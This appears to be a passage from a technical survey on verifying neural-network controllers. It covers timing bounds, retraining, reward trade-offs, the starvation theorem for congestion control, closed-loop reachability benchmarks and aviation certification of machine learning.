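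In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) timed the networks that help control DIII-D, an American fusion experiment. One has 32,000 parameters, about as many as the ReLU version of Aurora. On a single processor core, it responded within 3.9 microseconds in 99% of cycles when the researchers used XLA, a compiler that optimises the whole network. With Keras2c, the simpler code generator the facility uses now, it took 32 microseconds. An A100 graphics processor took 37 microseconds, because for such a small network, copying the data and starting the calculation take longer than the arithmetic. One core was faster than the A100 for every network with up to 185,000 parameters.

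Keras2c code takes about 1 to 2 nanoseconds per parameter, which gives a rough estimate of run time for other controllers. The last row shows the pendulum network from the Simplex experiments.

| Controller | Parameters | Estimated time to run | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 34,000 | 30 to 70 µs | roughly one round trip, often tens of milliseconds |
| Pensieve | 27,000 or 103,000 | 30 to 210 µs | about 4 seconds |
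| CMARS, one slice | 2,200 to 3,700 | 2 to 7 µs | 50 milliseconds |
| Pendulum | 769 | 1 to 2 µs | 4 milliseconds |

By these estimates, none of the networks needs more than about 1% of its control period. A simple monitor adds very little time. Nesti and colleagues measured at most 0.4 microseconds for the formula that checks whether their pendulum is still recoverable. Their rover can travel 30 centimetres in the 100 milliseconds its monitor may take to trigger a stop.

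Some detectors are much slower. Randomised smoothing with 1,000 noisy copies of the input would take about 4 milliseconds for a network of Aurora's size, even with the faster compiler. That would be fast enough for CMARS, but it would leave the pendulum controller no time to act.

Proofs, and explanations that come with a proof, take too long to compute between two decisions. At diffRL's limit of ten minutes per query, a sufficient explanation of one Aurora decision could take up to 90 minutes, and checking one robustness property of CMARS, which requires 210 queries, could take up to 35 hours. Most queries finish well before the limit, but even those are too slow to run between decisions.

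### The worst case

The estimate for the pendulum leaves out almost all of the delay. Nesti and colleagues measured between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds for the round trip from the trusted virtual machine to the neural network. The network has only 769 parameters, so most of that time must come from Linux, the software framework that runs the network, and the messages between the two machines. The slowest of the 10,000 trips left only 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period, and at one trip per period, the test covered only 40 seconds of operation.

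A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting conditions. In *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues say that finding an upper bound on this time is a necessary step in developing hard real-time systems, in which a missed deadline counts as a failure. Measurements can show only that the worst case is at least as long as the slowest run so far. Static timing analysis calculates an upper bound from the program and a model of the processor. This bound can be correct but far too pessimistic, as can a verifier's bounds on a network's output.

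A feed-forward network does the same number of multiplications for every input, which makes its timing easier to analyse. The processor's caches, pipelines and branch predictors make the analysis harder. Aurora's weights, for example, fill about 138 kilobytes, or some 2,150 of the 64-byte blocks in which a processor typically moves data. If another program has pushed all the weights out of the cache, and fetching each block from main memory takes 100 nanoseconds, one decision takes an extra 215 microseconds. An analyst who cannot prove that the weights are still in the cache has to add this delay to the bound, however rarely it happens.

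*Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) explains that the source code of common neural network frameworks is often unsuitable for static timing analysis, so developers must rely on measurements, which give only weak guarantees. It proposes compiling the trained network into C code that uses only simple constructs. *ACETONE* (2022) also generates C code from a trained network, and the static analysis tool OTAWA can then assess the code's worst-case execution time.

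A late action can break a property that a verifier has proved. Over a full link, the toy congestion controller never goes five intervals without a cut if x₁ stays at 0.9 and latency growth x₂ rises by at least 0.2 after every interval without one. Suppose each output now takes effect one interval late. If x₂ is 0 in an interval with a cut, it could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the next five. The sender would act on readings of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, none of which produces a cut. Five intervals would then pass without a cut, violating the guarantee even though the network still computes the function in the proof.

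### Shared processors and GPUs

A fast network can miss its deadlines when other programs share its hardware. Chen and colleagues ran a network of 160,000 parameters, which had a deadline every millisecond, on the same core as four busy programs. It missed 19,935 of its 20,000 deadlines. When they gave the network real-time priority, so that the operating system ran it before the other programs, it missed none.

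Priorities help less on a GPU, because a calculation that has started there normally runs to the end. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025), a survey of GPUs in real-time systems, lists this among the main obstacles, along with variable running times and competition for resources. When Chen and colleagues added two networks with millions of parameters to the A100, the small networks missed 8.8% of their one-millisecond deadlines. Merging all the networks that run at the same rate into one program solved this, but each small network then took 823 microseconds to respond, which is longer than the 200 microseconds allowed for the one that predicts bursts at the edge of the plasma.

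Moving the small networks to a processor core unexpectedly caused a large network that had met all its deadlines to miss some, because the GPU now sat idle between calculations and lowered its clock speed. Timing each network alone would not have revealed either problem.

Reserving a processor core doesn't solve the problem either. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, ran image classifiers on a GPU and kept one core free for the program that launched them, while other cores handled files and filled memory. One classifier had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest run took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest. A controller that acts every 50 milliseconds, as CMARS does, would have missed a decision.

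Sinha and colleagues at the GPU maker NVIDIA avoid these delays by keeping the whole loop on the GPU, from sensor data to output. Under the same background load, the gap between the fastest and slowest run was at most 86 microseconds for all five classifiers. Running several such loops at once still made them slower and less regular, because they share caches and memory. These figures are also measurements, so they do not give an upper bound.

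Engineers can make timing more predictable by leaving some hardware unused. *DARIS* (2025) notes that running one network at a time on a GPU makes its timing predictable but lowers throughput. Its scheduler shares the GPU among networks and predicts each one's execution time from its longest recent run, which is reasonable where an occasional late answer does no harm. *MultiVic* (2025) instead proposes a new processor designed for predictable timing.

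Some safety measures increase the computing load. According to *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026), international guidance on AI in safety functions suggests running several different networks and combining their outputs by vote. All the networks then have to finish before the deadline, or the system needs a rule for voting without the late outputs.

### When retraining is faster than verification

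A bound on execution time normally still holds after retraining, because new weights need the same number of multiplications, but a proof about the outputs normally has to be redone. If an operator retrains CMARS every night and a property takes 35 hours to check, the newest version will never have a proof. The operator can keep the last verified version in service, but it may be poorly suited to the conditions that made retraining necessary.

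Testing each new version on old counterexamples, as Ouroboros does, saves time on versions that fail but not on those that pass. A proof with some margin can sometimes carry over to the new version. Suppose retraining lowers the constant in the toy controller's second unit from 1 to 0.9. The output y can then fall by at most 0.1, so a proof that y ≥ 0.1 in some region would still guarantee y ≥ 0 there. The proof for fairly good conditions (x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5) cannot carry over, because the minimum of y there was exactly 0. In a deep network, the possible change grows from layer to layer, so reusing proofs this way works only for small updates.

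For a system that retrains often, a Simplex monitor may offer the only guarantee that remains valid after each retraining, because it does not depend on the network's weights.

### What a single reward hides

Training needs one number to maximise, so designers add their objectives together with weights. In its simplest form, Pensieve's reward for a video is

Σqₙ − 4.3·ΣTₙ − Σ|qₙ₊₁ − qₙ|,

where qₙ is the bitrate of chunk n in megabits per second and Tₙ is the number of seconds that the picture freezes while the chunk downloads. The last sum penalises changes in quality. Three very different streams of ten chunks can earn the same total:

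| Stream | Quality | Freezing penalty | Switching penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all chunks at 1.85, no freezing | 18.5 | 0 | 0 | 18.5 |
| all chunks at 2.85, about 2.3 seconds of freezing | 28.5 | 10 | 0 | 18.5 |
| five chunks at 4.3 and five at 1.85, with five switches | 30.75 | 0 | 12.25 | 18.5 |

A viewer would notice the difference immediately, but the training algorithm doesn't favor any of them. The total does weakly limit each part. Ten chunks at the top bitrate would give a quality of 43, so a stream that scores 18.5 can freeze for at most (43 − 18.5)/4.3, or about 5.7 seconds. That is a lot for a 40-second video, and an average over many viewers doesn't guarantee even this limit for any one viewer.

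The effect of the weights can also depend on network conditions. Aurora's reward gives 10 points for each packet per second and subtracts 100 for five percentage points of loss. On a link that carries 100 packets per second, that penalty cancels a tenth of the points for throughput. On one that carries 1,000, it cancels a hundredth, so the same formula penalizes loss much less relative to throughput on fast links.

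CMARS sets a separate limit on agreement violations, but the limit applies to the average, so violations can still exceed it at times. An operator who wants guarantees on freezing, loss or violations in every case has to state each as a property and verify it separately.

### Pareto trade-offs

One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A controller that no other dominates is Pareto-optimal, so improving it on one objective makes it worse on another. For example, giving the verifier's score more weight in Canopy's training reduced delay but also reduced link use. Neither version dominates the other, so the choice depends on what the operator needs.

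Changing the weights cannot reach every Pareto-optimal controller. Suppose three controllers have these scores out of ten for throughput and low delay:

- A scores 10 and 0.
- B scores 0 and 10.
- C scores 4 and 4.

None of A, B and C dominates another. With a weight of w on throughput and 1 − w on delay, C's total is 4 for every w, while the better of A and B has at least 5. Training on a weighted reward would therefore never favour C, even though only C scores at least 3 on both. An operator with minimum standards should build them into training as constraints instead of looking for the right weights.

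### Does a proved property cost accuracy?

Requiring a network to satisfy a property adds an objective, which could make the network worse at its main task. In *vPALs*, He, Yeung and colleagues (2024) studied this on networks that predict how slowly an application will run on a shared computing cluster. The cluster's manager can use the forecast to decide whether to move a task to another machine. The inputs include the share of time that programs spend waiting for a processor or a disk. The main property is monotonicity, meaning the predicted delay must not fall when waiting times rise.

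vPALs uses the Ouroboros loop of retraining on counterexamples. He and colleagues compared each verified network with one trained for equally long without the verifier:

| Application | Counterexamples that the unverified network got right | Rounds of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Mindspore (training a neural network) | 0% | a few |
| MySQL (database) | 12.5% | a few hundred |
| Solr (search) | 82.3% | tens |

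The verified networks got all the counterexamples right, and their accuracy on ordinary test data was about 3% higher. The gain may not carry over to new workloads, because He and colleagues averaged their data minute by minute and shuffled it before setting a fifth aside for testing, so minutes from the same run could end up in both the training and test sets. They also started with five applications, but training for Redis, another database, never converged, perhaps because its delays were only weakly related to the chosen inputs, and a web server's delays hardly varied.

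Ouroboros's other networks also kept nearly all their accuracy on normal tests, but Canopy lost some link utilization, and certified image classifiers seem to lose the most performance.

How much accuracy a network loses by satisfying a property probably depends on whether the property is true of the world. More waiting makes programs slower, so a network that predicts otherwise is wrong, and correcting it loses no accuracy. But robustness can require a network to ignore useful information. Suppose an intrusion detector can rely on a fragile feature that is right 90% of the time or a robust one that is right 80%. Choosing the robust feature lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on ordinary traffic, but accuracy stays at 80% when an attacker controls the fragile feature.

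### Requirements that a useless controller meets

A controller whose output never changes passes every robustness and monotonicity check. A toy controller that always outputs y = 0 would also satisfy "never cut the rate in fairly good conditions", but it would be useless on a congested link. An engineer can exclude it by adding a requirement to act, such as "y must be at most −0.1 when x₂ is at least 0.7".

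A constant forecast would also satisfy the monotonicity property in vPALs. The vPALs training loop prevents this by accepting a network only when its prediction error is also below a threshold. Training against a list of properties without such a measure of usefulness can reward a network for doing nothing.

### Requirements that no controller can meet

Adding requirements carries the opposite risk. Suppose an engineer wants the toy controller to obey two rules:

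- Never cut when x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5.
- Always cut when x₂ ≥ 0.4.

Each rule sounds reasonable, but both apply at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.45, where the first requires y ≥ 0 and the second requires y < 0, so no network can obey both. A loop that retrains on counterexamples would never finish, because each repair for one rule would create violations of the other. The engineer might blame the size of the network or the training settings.

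A short check before training would have found the conflict:

1. Compare the input ranges of the two rules. They overlap if, for every input, the larger of the lower limits does not exceed the smaller of the upper limits. Here they overlap for x₁ from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.5.
2. Compare the outputs that the rules allow in the overlap. If they have no value in common, the rules conflict.

Checking pairs in this way is enough when the output is a single number and each rule allows one unbroken range, but not when a controller like Pensieve chooses from a list. Suppose three rules apply to the same input. The first allows bitrates 1 and 2, the second allows 2 and 3, and the third allows 1 and 3. Every pair of rules has a bitrate in common, but no bitrate satisfies all three. An SMT solver can search for an input at which the rules together forbid every action. This query doesn't include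 the neural network, so it is usually far easier to solve than a verification query.

Two rules can conflict even if their regions don't overlap. Suppose the engineer changes the second rule to "y ≤ −0.1 when x₂ > 0.5". The regions now only touch, but y would have to drop by 0.1 the moment x₂ passes 0.5, which is impossible because a ReLU network's output is continuous. If a robustness rule also limits the change in y to twice the change in x₂, the engineer has to leave a gap of at least 0.05 between the regions. If the rules pass all these checks, some function could obey them, but a small network may still be unable to, or training may fail to find one that does.

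### A limit on fairness that training cannot remove

Some conflicts come from the network of links and senders, so comparing a controller's rules cannot reveal them. Operators want congestion control to use links fully, keep delays short and steady, and share capacity fairly. Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan (2022), in *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control*, proved that under certain conditions no algorithm can do all three. Their theorem covers two senders that use the same algorithm on one link, and it makes four assumptions:

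- The algorithm is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same delays always produce the same sending rate.
- On a steady link, it eventually uses at least a fixed fraction f of the capacity. Even 1% is enough.
- On a steady link, the round-trip time settles into a range no wider than δ, however fast the link is.
- Other parts of the path can delay each packet by up to D, where D is more than 2δ. Wi-Fi equipment that sends acknowledgements in batches, for example, can add tens of milliseconds.

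For any ratio s, however large, there is then a situation in which one sender gets at least s times the throughput of the other, permanently. Arun and colleagues call this starvation. The proof builds such a situation:

1. List link speeds so that each is s/f times the one before. The list never ends, but the delays at which the algorithm settles all lie within a limited range. Two speeds, C₁ and a much higher C₂, must therefore produce almost the same delays.
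2. Put two senders on a shared link of speed C₁ + C₂, each in the state it would have reached alone on its own link. Choose the extra delays so that the first sender sees exactly what it would see on a link of speed C₁, and the second what it would see at C₂. Because the two sets of delays are so similar, this takes no more than D.
3. Each sender now behaves as if it were alone. The first gets at most C₁ and the second at least f × C₂, which is at least s × C₁.

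If TCP Vegas keeps four packets in the queue, they cause a delay of 0.5 milliseconds at 96 megabits per second and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 megabits per second. An error of 0.45 milliseconds in measuring this delay can therefore change Vegas's sending rate tenfold.

Arun and colleagues also produced severe unfairness with real software on an emulated link of 120 megabits per second:

| Algorithm | What differed between the two senders | Slower sender | Faster sender |
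|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | round trips of 40 and 80 milliseconds | 8.3 Mbit/s | 107 Mbit/s |
| Copa | an error of 1 millisecond in the delay of one packet | 8.8 Mbit/s | 95 Mbit/s |
| PCC Vivace | one received acknowledgements only every 60 milliseconds | 9.9 Mbit/s | 99.4 Mbit/s |

BBR and PCC Vivace make some random choices, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, but they came close to starvation anyway.

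The theorem applies both to formulas written by engineers and to those learned by networks. Aurora's reward penalises delay, which pushes Aurora towards the short, steady queues in the third assumption. If a trained version with fixed weights settles that way and uses links efficiently, some pattern of delays will starve one of two Aurora senders, whatever those weights are. The proofs about Aurora would not reveal this starvation, because they describe a single sender's decisions.

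An algorithm can avoid starvation by giving up one of the assumptions. TCP CUBIC lets delays grow until packets are lost. In a simulation by Arun and colleagues, one CUBIC sender got 3.2 times the other's throughput, which is unfair but not starvation. Limiting the range of link speeds also helps. They calculated that an algorithm could keep one sender's rate within twice the other's over roughly a thousandfold range of speeds, given 10 milliseconds of extra delay and a maximum round trip of 100 milliseconds.

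Agarwal, Arun and Seshan (2026), in *FRCC*, present the first congestion control algorithm with a proof that it avoids starvation despite such delays. In most algorithms, the queueing delay tells each sender what rate to use, so a small error can mean a huge difference in rate. In FRCC, the delay tells it what share of the link to take:

target share = min(1, D/delay).

A share cannot exceed 1, which limits the damage from any error. Each sender regularly sends a burst of extra packets to test whether its current share is above or below the target. These bursts make the delay vary by more than D, so the theorem's third and fourth assumptions no longer both hold.

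The protection adds queueing delay. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that four senders would need about 40 milliseconds of queueing to tolerate 10 milliseconds of extra delay. Their proofs also assume buffers large enough to avoid losses, and the design does not yet handle senders that use other algorithms. They argue that adjusting the parameters of older designs cannot achieve the same result. For example, Vegas could tolerate 10 milliseconds of extra delay at 100 megabits per second, but only with settings that would cause a full second of queueing at 1 megabit per second. A learned controller could in principle discover FRCC's strategy, but a reward that penalises every rise in delay would train it to avoid that strategy.

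## From a proof about the network to a safety claim about the system

The proof that FRCC avoids starvation covers the senders and the link together. A verifier usually analyses a neural network by itself, so an engineer who wants to claim that the whole system is safe must also show that the property expresses what safety requires, the model of the environment is accurate, the proof covers repeated decisions, and the deployed system matches the one analysed.

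### How a safety claim can fail while the proof holds

Suppose the toy congestion controller sends over a link where 90% of packets get through, so x₁ = 0.9. Raising the sending rate makes latency grow faster, so let the next reading of latency growth be x₂ + 0.1y. While x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.9, y = 1.9 − 3x₂, and the next reading is

0.19 + 0.7x₂.

If x₂ starts between 0.5 and 0.6, it moves towards 0.633 and never passes it. This proves the property "latency growth never exceeds 0.7". The engineer concludes that the sender will not fill the buffer.

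The conclusion is wrong because the property limits the wrong quantity. At x₂ = 0.633 the controller outputs zero, which leaves its rate unchanged, so latency keeps growing at the same speed until the buffer is full. The engineer should have limited the latency itself. A verifier cannot catch this mistake, since the property is true.

Suppose instead that limiting latency growth is enough, but a change in rate affects it seven times as strongly as the engineer assumed. The next reading is then x₂ + 0.7y, so from x₂ = 0.5, where y = 0.4, latency growth rises to 0.78. The proof is still valid, but only for the link in the model.

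Even with the correct figure of 0.7, a proof about one decision can be misleading. Any x₂ between 0.6 and 0.65 leads to a next reading of at most 0.67. But successive readings swing from one side of 0.633 to the other, and each swing is 10% larger than the last. If the readings start at 0.6, the ninth new one is about 0.71, which is above 0.7.

The deployed software may also differ from the version the engineer analysed. Rounding is one cause, but a mistake in preparing the inputs can do more harm. Suppose the original link model and every weight in the network are correct, but the deployed code mistakenly halves latency growth before passing it to the network. When the true value is 0.6, the network receives 0.3 and outputs 1 instead of 0.1. Latency growth rises to 0.7 and then to 0.785.

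### Following sets of states around the loop

Closed-loop reachability is the main way to cover repeated decisions when the engineer has a physical model of the system. A tool begins with a set that contains every possible starting state, then repeats three steps:

1. It encloses all the actions the network could output for states in the set.
2. It encloses all the states the physical system could pass through while carrying out those actions, up to the next decision.
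3. It checks whether this enclosure touches an unsafe region, then starts again from the states possible at the end of the period.

The physical model usually consists of differential equations, which describe how fast each quantity changes. Most cannot be solved exactly, so many tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial that approximates the solution, plus an interval that bounds the error.

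If the enclosures never touch the unsafe region, no run of the model can reach it. If they do touch it, the result may be just "unknown", because an enclosure also contains states that the system cannot reach. These extra states become part of the next starting set, so the error can grow with every decision.

The toy controller on its original link shows how quickly this can happen with plain intervals:

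| New readings | True range of x₂ | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 to 0.600 | 0.500 to 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.540 to 0.610 | 0.510 to 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.588 to 0.622 | 0.495 to 0.715 |
| 6 | 0.618 to 0.629 | 0.382 to 0.865 |

The true range shrinks by 30% each time, while the calculated range grows by 30%. It grows because interval arithmetic adds the highest x₂ to the highest action, even though the controller outputs its highest action at the lowest x₂. After three readings, the calculation can no longer rule out a value above 0.7. A better network verifier would not help, because the bounds on y are already exact for each range of x₂.

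The remedy is to track how the action depends on the state. If we write the starting values as x₂ = 0.55 + 0.05e, where e ranges from −1 to 1, the action is y = 0.25 − 0.15e and the next reading is 0.575 + 0.035e, which gives exactly the true range. Zonotopes and Taylor models carry such formulas from step to step. A ReLU that switches between active and inactive, or a curved physical equation, does not fit such a formula exactly, so the tool adds a new error term. These terms accumulate until the tool has to merge some of them to keep the calculation manageable, and merging again discards part of the dependence.

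Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes also reduces the error, but with many variables the number of boxes soon becomes too large, as it does for a single network.

### What four tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition that compares closed-loop tools without ranking them. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses a curved kind of zonotope, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the physics. CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models, but bounds the network with CROWN. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes (shapes with flat sides).

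In the table, "refuted" means a tool found a run that breaks the requirement, and a dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight, 3 controllers | 3 proved | 3 proved | 2 proved | 3 proved |
| Unicycle-style car reaching a target | proved | proved | – | proved |
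| VerticalCAS collision avoidance, 8 cases | 3 proved, 5 refuted | 3 proved, 5 refuted | – | 2 proved, 2 refuted |
| Single pendulum | proved | proved | refuted | proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | proved | – | proved |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Airplane | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Attitude of a rigid body | proved | proved | unclear | proved |
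| Quadrotor | proved | proved | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved | proved | – | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller starting set | unknown | – | – |

Of the 23 cases, 21 were settled by at least one tool, though VerticalCAS was settled only under a simplified model of the pilot. No tool fully settled the docking or cart-pole benchmarks. The cart-pole controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 decisions over the ten seconds that the requirement covers, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the growth of the error to this high frequency. CORA succeeded only after the range of each of the four starting variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

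The docking requirement limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this curved limit. But in CORA's analysis the enclosure grew out of control even though the simulated runs looked stable, so the limit may not be the only problem.

Reducing the starting set can make a proof much less useful than it sounds. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after shrinking six starting ranges to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. CORA verified the quadrotor for the full starting set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach did too, but it had to divide the set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour.

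In the navigation benchmark, where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller trained in the usual way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states. The double pendulum benchmark shows that a controller labeled "more robust" can still violate its requirement. That requirement was stricter than the other controller's, however, so the results do not show which controller is better.

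None of the networks has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. Aurora would fit within these limits, and verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, so the main difficulty comes from the physical model and the repeated decisions. The tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### How much depends on the model

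In the VerticalCAS benchmark, an assumption about the pilot's behavior can determine the result. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten seconds. After most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The tools analyzed a simpler problem in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

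When the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it safe with the middle choice and unsafe with the worst one. At 19.5 feet per second, it is safe in both cases. The result at 19.5 feet per second still does not establish the original requirement, which covers every possible choice at every step. A pilot who mixes responses could receive different advisories and end up in a state that neither simplified analysis covers.

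The single pendulum depends on how the engineer models the controller's timing. Three tools assumed that the network acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its action in between, and they proved that the pendulum reaches a safe angle in time. immrax can only model a network that reacts continuously. It found a run that arrives too late. Both results can be correct, because they describe different loops. (For the attitude benchmark, the immrax results table reports a violation but the text reports a proof, so the outcome is uncertain.)

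These benchmarks at least come with complete equations of motion, but an internet path has queues, other senders and a capacity that changes without warning. whiRL avoided this problem by allowing any change in network conditions. A more specific model would exclude whiRL's impossible counterexamples and give tighter enclosures, but the proof would no longer apply when the real link behaves differently. An engineer can record the model's assumptions and have a runtime monitor check them. In the toy example, a monitor could compare each new reading of latency growth with x₂ + 0.1y and switch to a fallback controller when the difference is too large.

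### When learned controllers share a network

A link could respond seven times as strongly as expected because it has seven senders. If seven copies of the toy controller share the link, receive the same readings and act at the same moment, their effects add up, and latency growth changes by 0.7y instead of 0.1y. With one copy on the link, latency growth stays below 0.633, but with seven it goes from 0.5 to 0.78 in one step. The swings around 0.633 die out with up to six copies and grow with seven.

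Each proof is valid, but each assumes that nobody else changes their rate. The VerticalCAS analysis similarly assumes that the intruder flies level. If the intruder carried the same system and climbed or descended, the proof would not apply. None of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks has two learned controllers that affect each other.

One solution is to verify all the controllers together. Seven copies of Aurora's ReLU version would have 2,688 hidden units, and the tool would also have to track the state of every sender. The result would hold only for seven senders, but the number on a real link changes constantly.

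Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the combined system. Each controller has a contract that specifies what it guarantees, assuming the others stay within stated limits. An engineer verifies each controller against its own contract, then checks that the guarantees together satisfy all the assumptions. The reasoning is not circular if each controller's guarantee for one interval relies only on what the others did in earlier intervals.

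A contract also has to be detailed enough. Suppose three toy controllers share the link and x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.6. If the contract limits each controller to adding at most 0.04 to latency growth, the next reading could be as high as 0.6 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.72, so the limit of 0.7 can't be proved. A better contract uses the fact that all three controllers add less when latency growth is already high. It limits each controller to adding at most 0.1 × (1.9 − 3x₂). The next reading is then at most 0.57 + 0.1x₂, which is no more than 0.63, and the proof succeeds.

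Contracts seem realistic for CMARS, where one operator trains all the agents. The operator would still need a contract for the shared budget, because a proof that one agent requests enough capacity does not show that any is left when its turn comes. On the open internet, nobody can make other senders keep to a contract, so the engineer can only assume a limit on their behaviour and watch for violations.

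### EnnCore's attempt to join the three approaches

Most research on explanation, proof and protection from attack treats them separately. EnnCore, a British project led by the University of Manchester, set out to combine them. Manino, Carvalho and colleagues argue in *EnnCore* that nothing connects automated verification with explanation, which makes it hard to investigate a system after something goes wrong.

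Manino and colleagues planned for experts to use explanations to state their security requirements. A verifier would then check the requirements on the code that runs the network, and safeguards would protect it from attacks and unexpected behaviour. The main test cases were cancer diagnosis and forecasts of half-hourly household electricity use. For the electricity forecasts, they also wanted to protect customers' privacy, because detailed consumption data can reveal a lot about a household.

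Much of the project's published work concerns whether the analysed network matches the deployed one. Engineers often quantize a network, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The project's verifier analyses the quantized program at its limited precision. Manino and colleagues report that the verifier could verify networks and produce adversarial examples across 52 test cases, and that most runs on small and medium networks finished within minutes.

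According to *EnnCore*, UKRI's public record of the grant, a later tool, CEG4N, searches for a smaller number format for a network's values and uses a verifier to guarantee that this quantization leaves the network's output unchanged. The networks it produced were up to 72% more accurate than those from the best earlier methods. The project also released NeuroCodeBench, a set of 32 networks written in plain C with 607 safety properties. Leading software verifiers often gave wrong answers on it, partly because they did not fully support C's mathematical functions. After the benchmark became part of an international competition, the developers of about a dozen tools improved their support for neural network code.

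The researchers also developed BayLIME, a version of the explanation method LIME that gives more consistent results when someone repeats an explanation. According to the record, the work on cancer decisions is still in progress. EnnCore seems to have produced useful parts for a combined system, especially for checking deployed code, but the published results do not show how well the three approaches work together.

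### Proving only selected parts

Some cyber-physical systems now contain foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or other data. Verifiers cannot handle most requirements on these models, and engineers often cannot state the requirements precisely. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes leaving the model unverified and building the system so that its safety depends on parts that engineers can check.

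In this design, the foundation model turns camera images and other measurements into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects with positions and speeds. The model does not control the vehicle directly. Conventional software plans from the description, and engineers verify the planner and the interfaces. A contract for each interface covers details such as units, coordinates, time limits and uncertainty. When conditions fall outside the contract, the model should output "unknown" instead of a guess, and a Simplex monitor can switch to a verified controller.

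Suppose an engineer proves that a car keeps two metres away from every pedestrian if the reported positions are accurate to half a metre. If the foundation model fails to detect a pedestrian, the car may hit that person even though the proof is valid. According to the proposal, perception errors carry over into the description. Contracts can therefore state probabilities, but even rare failures add up when a car processes many images a second.

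The design still helps in practice because it separates what a verifier can check from what needs tests and statistics, so engineers know where to look for the remaining risk. But the paper is a research agenda and does not report a system built this way, so it is unclear how much the restrictions would reduce performance.

### What certifiers accept today

Aviation has the most developed approval process for networks of this kind. Aircraft software has an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The usual standards require engineers to trace code back to written requirements and to test every part of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why this works badly for neural networks. The weights do not correspond to individual requirements, and a single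 test can run all of the code.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current guidance in 2024 and describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks below levels A and B that engineers trained offline with supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. Aurora, Pensieve and CMARS learned by reinforcement, so a similar controller for an aircraft would not qualify, even with proofs about its behavior. The ACAS Xu networks did learn from known answers, but collision avoidance is probably too critical to qualify.

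EASA asks applicants for evidence of robustness and for numerical bounds on how well a network generalises to new data. It is exploring formal proof as one of several kinds of evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, jointly applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that such methods can help meet key objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The network supports maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test whether proofs would be enough for a flight control system.

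A proposed new version of the guidance would cover reinforcement learning and operations without a human present. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until August 12.

European and American standards bodies are also writing a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first version covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Slides by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The page also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, planned for June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues' outline of the standard covers requirements, data, training, verification and integration, but does not mention a requirement for formal proof.

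The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. Collins's initial submission described the network's design, operating conditions and training data, and included test results. The FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates too much on how engineers develop a network and too little on the finished product. The characteristics it wants applicants to address include sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes. A robustness proof can bound that change, so proofs may fit the FAA's approach well even though it does not require them.

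The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to choose and use formal methods to prove that a neural network is robust. It does not specify which property a particular system needs, so an engineer could follow it carefully and still prove a limit on latency growth when the real danger is a full buffer.

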